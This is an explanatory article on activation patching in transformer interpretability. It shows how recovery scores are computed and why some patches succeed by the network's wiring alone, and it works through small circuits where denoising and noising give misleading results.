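# When a Successful Activation Patch Is Uninformative

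## How an activation patching experiment works

Activation patching is a way to find out which internal parts of a neural network influence its output. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies some of the internal values from one run into the other, and checks whether the output shifts toward that of the run they came from. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into something people can understand. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls it the field's de facto standard instrument for attributing a behaviour to components. The technique has also begun to reach non-experts. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives them a browser interface in which they patch a large language model by dragging one cell of a grid onto another.

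Patching appeals to researchers because replacing a value inside a network and seeing the output change shows that the value has an effect, whereas reading the value shows at most that it correlates with a behaviour. But an effect can arise for many reasons, some of which follow from the network's wiring alone, so a successful patch may lend little support to the explanation a researcher has in mind. Recognising these cases requires some knowledge of the wiring and of the exact procedure.

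### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which split their input text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Models differ in how they split text. Lincroft and colleagues note that one version of Meta's Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is any value or vector the model computes along the way.

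Each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads, of which a layer has several, move information between positions: a head working at one position assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, collects a transformed version of their vectors in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the stream. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time and moves nothing sideways. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write a layer as two additions. With $x_i^{l}$ for the residual stream vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, and leaving out a rescaling step before each component, they are

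$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_h \text{Attn}^{l,h}\left(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1}\right), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^{l}\left(x_i^{\text{mid}}\right).$$

The formula for position $i$ contains no vector from a later position. In "The Colosseum is in", the vector at "The" therefore contains no information about the Colosseum in any layer, while the vector at "in" may contain information from the whole prompt. Each sum also includes the old vector, so information can stay in the stream without passing through a given component. This is why Vaidyanathan and colleagues stress that every component in a transformer has a bypass around it.

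After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The logits at the final position give the model's prediction for the next token. If the model continues "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", some attention head must have carried information about the Colosseum to the position of "in", since only attention moves information between positions.

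### One experiment, step by step

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the procedure with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which a capable model completes with "Rome" and "Paris". Suppose a researcher suspects that, by layer 10, the model has gathered the information it needs about the landmark at the last token of the landmark's name. The researcher could test this as follows.

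1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. This is the donor run.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and record the logits for "Paris" and "Rome". This is the recipient run, still untouched.
3. Start the recipient run again. When it has finished layer 10, overwrite the residual stream vector at the last token of "Colosseum" with the vector saved at the last token of "Louvre". Then let the model compute the remaining layers as usual.
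4. Compare the output with the outputs of the two unpatched runs.

The site of a patch is the location it overwrites, which here is the whole residual stream vector at one layer and token position.

The patched run mixes activations from the two prompts. Layers 1 to 10 have processed the Colosseum prompt, and the positions of "is" and "in" still hold any information about the Colosseum that reached them by then. From layer 11 onwards, attention heads at those positions can also read a vector from the Louvre prompt. If the model had already moved the information that determines the answer to "in" by layer 10, the overwrite comes too late and the answer stays "Rome". If later layers still retrieve that information from the landmark's name, the answer shifts towards "Paris".

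Researchers usually repeat the patch across layers and positions, or patch something smaller than the whole vector. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the options, which range from the output of a full layer to single attention heads, neurons, and directions in activation space that correspond to no single neuron.

If "Colosseum" takes four tokens and "Louvre" takes two, the token positions in the two prompts do not line up, and the researcher has to decide by hand which ones correspond. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, avoid this by replacing key words only with similar words that have the same number of tokens.

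The choice of donor also determines what the experiment can detect. A Louvre donor changes only the landmark. An Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead help to locate where the model represents the language, and a pair of prompts ending in "the city of" and "the country of" would help to locate the components that select which attribute to recall. The experiment can't detect components that respond only to what the two prompts share. For example, a component that represents only that a place name should come next computes the same value in both runs, so patching it changes nothing, however much the model depends on it.

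### Scoring the result

Patched outputs usually land somewhere between the two unpatched ones, so researchers need a scale. A common choice starts from the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Recovery is the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{recipient}}{\text{donor} - \text{recipient}}.$$

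A value of 0 means the patch did not change the score, and 1 means the patched run's score matches the donor's. Zhang and Nanda normalise the logit difference this way. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, uses the same formula when copying clean hidden states into a corrupted run.

| Run | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Rome" | Difference |
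|---|---|---|---|
| Donor (Louvre) | 17 | 11 | 6 |
| Recipient (Colosseum) | 11 | 15 | −4 |
| Patched | 15.5 | 12 | 3.5 |

Recovery is (3.5 − (−4)) / (6 − (−4)) = 7.5 / 10 = 0.75. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so a difference of 3.5 makes "Paris" about 33 times as probable as "Rome". In the unpatched recipient run, "Rome" was about 55 times as probable as "Paris". The answer flips here at a recovery of 0.4, where the two cities tie, rather than at one half, and the tie would fall elsewhere with another pair of prompts.

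Recovery can also go below 0, when a patch pushes the output away from the donor's, or above 1, when it pushes the output past the donor's. The ratio becomes erratic if the two unpatched runs hardly differ, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, requires the denominator to be positive and not too small.

The logit difference has an advantage over the logit of "Paris" alone because it doesn't change when a component raises the scores of all cities equally. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* gives another reason to use logits, which is that they vary more smoothly than probabilities from one patch to the next. Like every score, the logit difference also has pitfalls.

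### Denoising and noising

Most studies label one prompt clean and the other corrupted. The model shows the behaviour under study on the clean prompt but not on the corrupted one, which is a changed version of it. If the behaviour is answering "Paris", the Louvre prompt is clean, and the experiment above copied clean activations into the corrupted run, which is called denoising. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run, in this case a vector from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run.

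According to Heimersheim and Nanda, denoising tests whether a site is sufficient for the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary. A site is sufficient if restoring it alone brings the behaviour back, and necessary if the behaviour breaks when that site alone loses its clean value. Both words are weaker here than in logic, because they hold only for the prompts in the experiment and with the rest of the network left in the state that the recipient prompt gives it.

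It is tempting to treat the two directions as mirror images, and they are not. Write $Y(p, q)$ for the score when the model runs on prompt $p$ while one component keeps the value it has on prompt $q$. Denoising then measures

$$Y(\text{corrupted}, \text{clean}) - Y(\text{corrupted}, \text{corrupted}),$$

and noising measures

$$Y(\text{clean}, \text{clean}) - Y(\text{clean}, \text{corrupted}).$$

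Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the two results differ by an interaction term, which measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. The term is zero if the effects of the component and of its bypass add up, but in real networks they often don't. The group ranked attention heads by importance using both patch directions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task whose prompts differ only in one singular or plural word, but only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium, a small language model from OpenAI, on a task of picking the right name to complete a sentence. A list of important heads therefore means little unless the direction of the patch is also given.

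### Origins and other names

The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. In the textbook example, a drug acts on a disease directly but also gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, which in turn affects the disease. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) gave neurons and attention heads the role that aspirin plays in this example. They compared GPT-2's response to two prompts. After "The nurse said that", the model strongly preferred "she" to "he" as the next word, and after "The man said that", the preference reversed. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept the nurse prompt but set that neuron to its value under the man prompt, which is the same operation as activation patching.

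In a separate experiment on pronouns, patching 10 well-chosen attention heads in the smallest standard GPT-2 matched the effect of patching all 144. The method also has an advantage over clinical trials, because a researcher can rerun a network on the same sentence as often as needed, while nobody can give the same patient two different treatments at the same moment.

In the same year, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) introduced the interchange intervention. This is the same operation, except that researchers first use a proposed algorithm to predict the outcome of each swap. Other names are causal tracing, which some authors reserve for a version that corrupts the input with random noise, and resample ablation, which usually means noising. Authors use these names inconsistently, so a reader has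 to check which run supplied the activations.

### What researchers want from a patch

Researchers use activation patching to learn where in a network a piece of information is located, which parts of the network use it, or, most ambitiously, which algorithm the network runs. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not answer the others.

Geiger and colleagues examined BERT, an early transformer whose positions can read in both directions, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differed by a single word, such as "plants" and "flowers". Some pairs also contained "not", which reverses the inference: "dancing" implies "moving", whereas "not moving" implies "not dancing". A simple algorithm solves the task by working out the relation between the two words and reversing it if "not" is present.

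The researchers first trained probes, small classifiers that predict the word relation from BERT's activations. The probes succeeded at 34 of the 36 places examined. Because the information is present almost everywhere, these results provide very little evidence about which copy the network uses.

The researchers then copied the vector at one promising site from each example into the run on every other, about 7 million patches in all. If the model uses the algorithm, the answer should flip when the two examples have opposite word relations and stay the same when the relations agree. Either prediction could have failed. The researchers found four sets of examples, the largest with 98 members, within which every swap came out as predicted, and calculated that random effects would almost never yield sets of that size. Because they had to search for these sets among 2,678 examples, the result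 supports only a modest claim about the algorithm, though one that the probes could not have supported.

The Louvre patch is further from such a claim. A recovery of 0.75 shows that, for this pair of prompts, the vector at the landmark's last token contains something that distinguishes the Louvre from the Colosseum and affects later computation. It does not show whether the vector already encodes the city or encodes only the landmark, from which a later layer looks up the city. It also does not identify the heads that carry the information onwards. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for patches that make a model refuse a request. Such a result supports the claim that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not the claim that the layer is the refusal mechanism. *From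 Approximation to Emergence* adds that a failed patch does not prove that a site is irrelevant.

The researcher can't tell from the 0.75 whether the model has looked up the city by layer 10. A model that had stored only the landmark's identity at that layer, and looked up the city at layer 15, could have produced the same number. Before counting any successful patch as support for an explanation, one has to ask whether the patch could have failed if that explanation were false.

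## Patches whose success is guaranteed by the network's wiring

Some patches are certain to succeed whichever explanation is correct. Their success follows from the order in which the network's parts read and write, regardless of what those parts have learned to compute, so a researcher can identify these patches before running an experiment.

### The proof

If a network's later layers receive information only through the activations passed on at a boundary between two layers, those activations determine the output. This is true of a standard transformer, whose layers communicate only through the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a channel that does no processing of its own.

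Let $s$ stand for all the activations that cross the line, which in a transformer are the residual stream vectors at every token position. Let $c$ stand for everything else that the later layers use and that both runs share, such as the weights, the position numbers and the rule that stops a head from reading later positions. If no connection bypasses the line, the output is some function $R$ of the two:

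$$y = R(s, c).$$

The donor run gives $y_d = R(s_d, c)$ and the recipient run gives $y_r = R(s_r, c)$. Now overwrite every entry of $s_r$ that differs from the matching entry of $s_d$. The other entries already agree, so at the line the patched run has exactly the state $s_d$, and its output is

$$R(s_d, c) = y_d.$$

The patched output equals the donor's, so recovery is 1 on any score that differs between the two runs. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove the same result for patches that replace a whole layer. They call a site a cut if its activations, together with what both runs share, determine the output.

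The proof requires only that $R$ always produce the same output for the same input. It holds whether $R$ looks up a city, counts letters or scrambles its input. A transformer with random weights would produce gibberish, but patching every position at any layer would still reproduce the donor's output exactly.

*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes through the steps of a transformer layer to confirm that no information bypasses the residual stream. An attention head sets its weights by comparing a query vector from its own position with a key vector from each position it can read, then uses those weights to combine the value vectors. It computes the queries, keys and values from the current residual stream, using fixed matrices and, for queries and keys, a rotation that depends only on the position number. The MLP also reads only the stream. Each layer's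 output therefore depends only on the stream it receives, and this holds for every later layer, up to the logits.

They also ran the experiment with "What is the capital of Australia?" as the donor prompt and "What language is spoken in France?" as the recipient prompt. They replaced the recipient's residual stream with the donor's at each of the 30 layers of SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, and the patched model answered "Canberra" every time. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the patched and donor outputs was exactly zero at every layer, which means the two probability distributions were identical. It was also zero at all 24 layers of a second model, Qwen2.5-0.5B.

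Qasim and colleagues' experiment is suited to its purpose of showing that the keys and values a model stores while writing are redundant. But if it were taken for a study of factual recall, it would imply that the model looks up Australia's capital at all 30 layers.

### Two networks with the same result

A network small enough to work through by hand shows what such a patch misses. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, use one with two layers, each of which adds its result to what it received (they go on to split it into separate paths, which allows finer patches):

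$$A = f_0(x) + x, \qquad Y = f_1(A) + A.$$

Let $f_1(a) = a^2$, and let the clean input be $x = 1$ and the corrupted input $x = 2$. We compare two versions of the network, one whose first layer doubles its input and one whose first layer contributes nothing.

| Output Y (recovery in brackets) | $f_0(x) = 2x$ | $f_0(x) = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 12 | 2 |
| Corrupted run | 42 | 6 |
| Corrupted run with clean $A$ | 12 (1) | 2 (1) |
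| Corrupted run with clean $f_0$ output | 20 (0.73) | 6 (0) |
| Corrupted run with clean $f_1$ output | 15 (0.90) | 3 (0.75) |

In the doubling network, the clean run has $A = 2 + 1 = 3$ and $Y = 9 + 3 = 12$, while the corrupted run has $A = 4 + 2 = 6$ and $Y = 36 + 6 = 42$. Everything that reaches the output passes through $A$, so copying the clean $A$ brings $Y$ back to 12. Copying only the clean output of $f_0$, which is 2, leaves the corrupted $x$ in the sum, so $A$ is 4 and $Y$ is 20, a recovery of (20 − 42) / (12 − 42) = 0.73.

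In the other network, $A$ is $x$, and patching it also gives a recovery of 1. But $f_0$ outputs 0 on both inputs, so patching its output changes nothing.

Patching only $A$ does not distinguish the two networks, even though the first layer produces two thirds of $A$ in one and could be removed without effect from the other. Patching the output of $f_0$ does distinguish them, but it does not identify the function $f_0$ computes. An $f_0$ that returned 7 for every input would also give a recovery of 0.

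The last row of the table shows why the proof excludes bypasses. Although $f_1$ is the last component that computes anything, patching its output does not achieve full recovery in either network, because the corrupted $A$ also reaches $Y$ directly.

### The rule for single positions

Most experiments patch one token position at a time, so the patch usually covers only part of what crosses the line. Let $D_\ell$ be the set of positions whose residual stream vectors differ between the two runs after $\ell$ layers, with $D_0$ for the embedding (the vectors that enter the first layer). By the proof, a patch that covers all of $D_\ell$ must succeed. A patch that covers none of it replaces vectors with identical vectors, so the output cannot change. After the final layer only the last position counts, because the model computes the logits for the next token from that vector alone. Some outcomes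 are therefore certain in advance for a transformer whose heads cannot read later positions:

| Prompts differ in | Site of the patch | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| one token | that token, at the embedding | 1 |
| any tokens | last token, after the final layer | 1 |
| the last token only | last token, at any layer | 1 |
| any tokens | a token before the first difference, at any layer | 0 |

TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a patching library, has a pair of prompts that differ in one token. A model should complete "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the answer becomes "John". Patching that token at the embedding amounts to retyping the prompt, so the network gives the donor prompt's answer.

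After one layer, the wiring no longer guarantees success. Attention weights come from a softmax, which in principle gives every readable position a weight above zero, so every position after the changed name picks up at least a trace of the difference. Whether those traces matter depends on the model. In GPT-2 small, patching the name still recovers nearly everything until layers 7 and 8, where the information moves to the last token. The wiring doesn't determine those layer numbers, so measuring them is a legitimate use of a sweep.

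In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) compared patches at the last two layers of Mamba-130M, a 24-layer non-transformer language model. Jiang had trained it further on two tasks: tracking whether a string of bits has contained an odd or even number of ones, and how deeply brackets are nested. Patching the answer position after the final layer gave a recovery of exactly 1.000 on both tasks, which Jiang calls trivial. Patching one layer earlier gave 0.975 and 0.984. These figures could have been lower, since the final layer still had access to the corrupted history at every other position. They suggest that the model does not fetch much of its answer from earlier positions in the final layer, but it could have done so in an earlier layer and produced the same figures.

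Researchers have long discounted successful patches near the output. When Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced facts through GPT-2 XL in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, they called the strong effect at the last token in the last layers unsurprising, because the model reads out its prediction there. The only effect they counted as a discovery was the one in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the late effect as expected for the same reason.

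Prompts that differ only in their last token are the most likely to mislead. For example, a model might complete "She lives in New" with "York" and "She lives in Los" with "Angeles". Earlier positions can't attend to the last token, so the vectors at "She", "lives" and "in" are the same in both runs at every layer. Patching the last position at any layer therefore swaps the answer, and a plot of recovery by layer is a flat line at 1. Someone could easily mistake that line for evidence that the last token carries the city throughout the network.

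Patches that are certain to fail are less likely to mislead, because they are easy to leave out. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026), a study of models that read both images and text, skips every position before the first differing token because patches there are certain to fail. The study patches in both directions and at four strengths, so a 60-token prompt in a 32-layer model would require 15,360 runs. If the first difference came at token 40, skipping the earlier positions would reduce that to 5,376.

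If the prompts differ in several tokens, patching only one of them isn't guaranteed to succeed, even at the embedding. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's film review example, the prompts differ in two words, an adjective and a verb. Patching either word alone at layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer, because the other word still came from the recipient prompt. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of instructions not to say a certain word, found almost no effect from patching a single position in layers 0 to 17. It gives a similar explanation, that later layers could still read the instruction at other positions.

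The more positions a patch covers, the closer its success is to guaranteed. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) swapped names in a prompt and measured how much patching restored the model's preference for the correct description. Patching the names alone restored 0.93 at layer 12 but about 0 at layer 24, and this drop indicates when the later layers stopped relying on the name positions. Patching the names together with the descriptions and certain marker tokens restored at least 0.86 at every layer. This second result locates the information much less precisely, because the information had far fewer unpatched positions to move to.

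### Why a certain success favours no explanation

Suppose a researcher is choosing between two explanations, $H_1$ and $H_2$, and observes a result $E$. Bayes' rule gives the odds after the experiment:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}.$$

The first factor on the right, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the result was under each explanation. A guaranteed success has a probability of 1 under both, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. If the success had a probability of 0.9 under $H_1$ and 0.3 under $H_2$, the ratio would be 3, and even odds would become 3 to 1.

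Repeating a patch that is guaranteed to succeed adds no evidence. Qasim and colleagues obtained 54 perfect results across their two models, but each has a likelihood ratio of 1, so together they provide no evidence about factual recall. A high score doesn't make up for a ratio of 1 either. In the example with two networks, a recovery of 1 from patching $A$ leaves the odds unchanged, while a recovery of 0.73 from patching the output of $f_0$ eliminates one of the networks.

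A hypothesis can also be guaranteed to succeed. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues express a hypothesis as a list of the routes through a network that matter for some behaviour, and score it by how much of the behaviour survives when they feed a different input into all the other routes. As they point out, the hypothesis that every route matters scores 100% by definition.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) encountered this problem when collecting patching results to train language models to predict them. Patching at certain combinations of token and layer always changed the answer, while patching elsewhere mostly left it the same. A model could have predicted the results well from location alone, without any insight into how the patched model handled a given prompt, so the researchers rebalanced the data. Some of these patterns may reflect what the patched models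 had learned rather than their wiring, but a result that can be predicted from location alone still provides little information about a particular prompt.

A guaranteed success shows that the layer contains the information only in the sense that the remaining layers can compute the donor's answer from the donor's vectors. This is true at every depth. The patch succeeds even at the embedding, where the vectors represent only the words of the prompt and their order. *Activation Patching the Residual Stream*, a tutorial, warns that a successful patch in a sweep shows that decisive information is present at a site, but not which component put it there.

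A likelihood ratio compares two particular explanations, so a patch that is useless for one question can be useful for another. The Louvre patch, for example, cannot show whether the model had looked up the city by layer 10, but its recovery of 0.75 is good evidence that the model had not yet moved all the necessary information to the last token.

### Where the guarantee breaks down

According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, patching a whole layer is sure to work if each layer takes only the previous layer's output as input, and if the two prompts have the same length, aligned positions and the same padding (filler tokens that bring prompts to a common length). Some networks and prompts violate these conditions, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

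Networks with hyper-connections have several residual streams side by side. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a model of this kind with four streams and 781 million parameters. If the rows of the matrix $x_l$ are the streams at layer $l$, the next layer's streams are

$$x_{l+1} = H_{\text{res}}\, x_l + H_{\text{post}}^{\top}\, F_l(H_{\text{pre}}\, x_l).$$

$H_{\text{pre}}$ combines the streams into one vector for the layer function $F_l$ to process, $H_{\text{post}}$ distributes the result over the streams, and $H_{\text{res}}$ mixes the streams with one another. If a patch copies only one stream from the donor, the other three still carry the recipient's values past the patch, so success is not guaranteed. When Peng and colleagues patched single streams, two of the four had more effect than the others, and only one kept a strong effect well into the middle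 layers. A researcher would have to patch all four at once to guarantee success.

Other architectures save memory by sharing keys and values across layers. If layer 20 reuses keys and values that layer 10 computed, a patch after layer 15 does not change them. Layer 20 then combines queries from the donor's stream with keys and values from the recipient's, and the output can fall anywhere between the donor's and the recipient's. The patch therefore has to include the shared keys and values.

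The later layers must also treat positions as they did in the donor run. Qasim and colleagues encountered this in Gemma 3-4B, where most layers let a head read only a window of recent tokens. When they recomputed keys and values from the residual stream without the special handling these windows require, accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, roughly chance. In addition to the residual stream, the layers needed the right position numbers and the right limits on what each head could read.

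Prompts of unequal length also fall outside the guarantee, because some positions have no counterpart. When such prompts are unavoidable, the TransformerLens tutorial suggests padding the shorter ones on the left so that the final tokens line up. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) instead keeps the model's response fixed and patches only positions within it. Patching one selected group of tokens recovered about 11% of the effect in each of two models, and patching two groups together recovered 16% and 19%. These figures are low, but they are more informative than a guaranteed 100%, because the prompt positions kept the recipient's activations and the patches were not guaranteed to recover any of the effect.

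The guarantee covers only the next token, not the rest of a longer answer. Suppose a researcher patches every prompt position after layer 10, and the model writes the first token of the donor's answer. To predict the second token, the model processes the first one from layer 1 upwards. In layers 1 to 10, heads at this new position read keys and values from the recipient's prompt, so the vector that reaches layer 11 there is not the donor's. If the researcher instead patches only the last position after the final layer, the patch affects only the next token, because no later layer reads the patched vector.

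Even so, the whole answer can appear to transfer. In *Activation Patching the Residual Stream*, the model must pick which of three listed people shares a profession with Albert Einstein, and the score uses only the first token of "Isaac Newton". The corrupted prompt replaces Einstein with Taylor Swift and keeps the same list. Once a patch makes the model write "Isaac", the model will almost certainly continue with "Newton" on either prompt, because it can copy the full name from the list. Scoring the second token as well would therefore add hardly any evidence.

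Finally, two rows of the single-position table assume that heads cannot attend to later tokens. Masked diffusion language models, which fill in missing words anywhere in a text, attend in both directions, as BERT does. In such a model, a different last token can change the vectors at every position, so patching the last position in a middle layer may fail, and patching an earlier position may have an effect. If the prompts differ in only one token, patching that token's embedding must still succeed.

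### Legitimate uses

When a network's wiring guarantees that a patch will succeed whatever the mechanism, the success can't help a researcher choose between two explanations of the model. It is still evidence that the researcher is copying the right activations to the right place, because success is certain if the code is correct but not if it has most kinds of bugs.

Jiang includes the final-layer patch as a check of this kind, and also describes errors that produce no warning. A Mamba layer returns its output separately from the residual stream, and the stored stream does not yet include that output, so a researcher who saves only the stream gets a vector from one layer too early. The error, relative to the true vector, was 0.31 in the middle of the network and over 0.90 at either end. In another family of models, the last vector in the standard list of saved activations has already gone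 through the final rescaling step, while an intervention on the last layer writes a vector that has not. Jiang had to abandon one comparison because of this mismatch. Copying either kind of wrong vector would usually move the recovery of a guaranteed patch away from 1.

Copying a run's activations back into the same run is a weaker check, because patching code that never executed would pass it too.

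Whole-state patches also provide a ceiling for narrower ones. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) tested a model on a task with and without worked examples. Accuracy was 66.0% with them and 40.0% without. Copying the full residual stream state from the run with examples raised accuracy to 65.5%, which closed 98.1% of the gap. Copying only a 73-dimensional part of the 4,096-dimensional vector raised it to 60.5%, or 78.8% of the gap, and copying the other 4,023 dimensions left it at 40.0%. The full patch shows that nearly the whole effect was available at that site for a narrower patch to recover. If the full patch had recovered only 80% of the gap, the narrow patch's 78.8% would have been nearly all of the available effect.

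Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend the whole-state patch as the reference for every narrower patch at the same site, because it requires no training and transfers only what the network itself computed there. A narrower patch can still move the output further than the whole-state patch does if the rest of the vector moves the output in the opposite direction. Methods that search for the most effective part of a vector often find such cases.

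## What patching reports in small circuits with a known mechanism

A patch that covers only part of the state can fail, but what researchers can infer from the result depends on how the components work together. This is easiest to see when they already know the mechanism of the circuit, the set of components that together produce a behaviour.

### AND gates and OR gates

Heimersheim and Nanda imagine three components, A, B and C, inside a larger network. C computes its value from A and B and is the only one of the three that connects to the output. Let A and B be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

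Suppose C = A AND B, so C is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Denoising A sets it to 1 in the corrupted run, but B is still 0, so C stays at 0 and the output doesn't change. Denoising B fails for the same reason. Noising either input sets C to 0 and breaks the behaviour.

If C = A OR B, the results reverse. Denoising either input switches C on, while noising either one has no effect because the other keeps C at 1. The table adds a third case, in which C is the sum of its inputs. The table's last row gives the interaction term, the noising effect minus the denoising effect.

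| Patch | C = A AND B | C = A OR B | C = A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoise A or B alone | no effect | restores the behaviour | restores half |
| Noise A or B alone | breaks the behaviour | no effect | removes half |
| Denoise C | restores the behaviour | restores the behaviour | restores the behaviour |
| Noise C | breaks the behaviour | breaks the behaviour | breaks the behaviour |
| Interaction for A or B | 1 | −1 | 0 |

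Denoising alone misses A and B in the AND circuit, and noising alone misses them in the OR circuit. Patching C gives the same result in all three circuits.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, turned this pattern into a rule for classifying the connections in GPT-2 small. A connection that matters only under noising belongs to an AND gate, one that matters only under denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one that matters under both belongs to a sum. To check the labels, they removed one or two connections into the same component. In AND gates the second removal added little damage, in OR gates a single removal did little damage, and in sums two removals did much more damage than one. The labels depend on the threshold for deciding that a connection matters. If the noising search keeps more connections than the denoising search, some sums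 will be mislabeled as AND gates. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the same number in both searches, although nothing guarantees that equally many connections matter under each.

Both patterns occur in the best-known circuit in a trained language model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small chooses "Mary" in sentences like the earlier example about John and Mary. The paper identified 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and heads called name movers copy the remaining name to the output.

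The heads that detect the repetition affect the output only if the later heads also work, so the arrangement resembles an AND gate. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched all 144 heads in both directions, using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. All nine heads involved in detecting the repetition ranked in the top 26 under noising, but only one did under denoising. One name mover showed the opposite pattern. Denoising it raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than any other head, but noising it lowered the difference by only 0.29.

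Networks built for testing rarely show such gaps. Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights, so the mechanism of each network is known exactly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction at any component in 99 of 129 such programs. A method that patches in only one direction could do well on these benchmarks and still miss important heads in GPT-2.

### The "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit

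In another example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the components work in sequence. A hypothetical model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps:

1. Attention head L0H0, in the first layer, copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace".
2. Neuron L1N42, in the second layer, responds to the combination of "Nobel" and "Peace" at that position and raises the logit of "Prize".

Nothing else in the model matters. The corrupted prompts consist of random English words.

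Noising the embedding of either word, the head's output or the neuron's output breaks the answer. Denoising a single site restores the answer only when that site is the neuron's output, because the neuron needs both "Nobel" and "Peace" as input. Denoising the head's output brings "Nobel" to a position that still holds a random word instead of "Peace", and denoising the embedding of "Peace" leaves "Nobel" missing.

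Denoising the neuron works because its clean value already includes the results of all the earlier computation. The head and both embeddings still have their corrupted values, but nothing after the neuron uses them. The patch's success therefore doesn't show that the neuron solves the task alone.

Unlike a whole-state patch, this one could have failed. If a second neuron had contributed half of the "Prize" logit, denoising L1N42 would have restored only the other half. The patch's success is therefore evidence that the difference between the prompts reaches the output through this neuron. It doesn't indicate how "Nobel" reached the neuron, because a different head, or two heads together, would have given the same result.

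Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that denoising finds a cross-section of a circuit, while noising finds its members. A cross-section is a set of sites that together intercept everything the circuit sends towards the output. This circuit has three:

- the embeddings of "Nobel" and "Peace"
- the head's output and the embedding of "Peace"
- the neuron's output.

Restoring any one of the three cross-sections is enough to restore the answer, so a researcher who has found one may have missed most of the circuit. A whole-state patch replaces a cross-section of every circuit the network could contain, so its success doesn't help identify which one the network uses.

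Corrupting one word at a time reveals more of the structure. If the corrupted prompts change only the first word, they still contain "Peace", and denoising the head alone restores the answer. If they change only the second word, the head copies "Nobel" in both runs, so patching it does nothing.

### Majority votes

Researchers also patch many components at once to check a proposed circuit. In Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' test, everything outside the proposed circuit receives a different input. They warn that passing this test shows that the proposed parts are sufficient, but not that the list is complete. Their example is a majority vote among identical components.

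Suppose a circuit outputs the majority vote of five voters, each giving 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Any three voters with clean values outvote the other two, so the hypothesis that only voters 1, 2 and 3 matter passes the patching test perfectly. So does the hypothesis that only voters 3, 4 and 5 matter, even though the two hypotheses differ on four of the five voters. In total, 16 sets of voters pass.

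Patching the voters one at a time is even less informative. Whether a researcher denoises or noises a single voter, the other four outvote it and the output doesn't change. A researcher who tried both would therefore find no important component, even though the voters together determine the output.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues think a softer version is more realistic, in which several correlated heuristics feed a function that levels off. For example, suppose each of five heuristics adds 2 to the input of a sigmoid on the clean prompt and subtracts 2 on the corrupted one. With all five clean, the input is 10 and the output is 0.99995. With four clean and one corrupted, the input is 6 and the output is still 0.998, so a circuit that leaves out one heuristic would look almost perfect.

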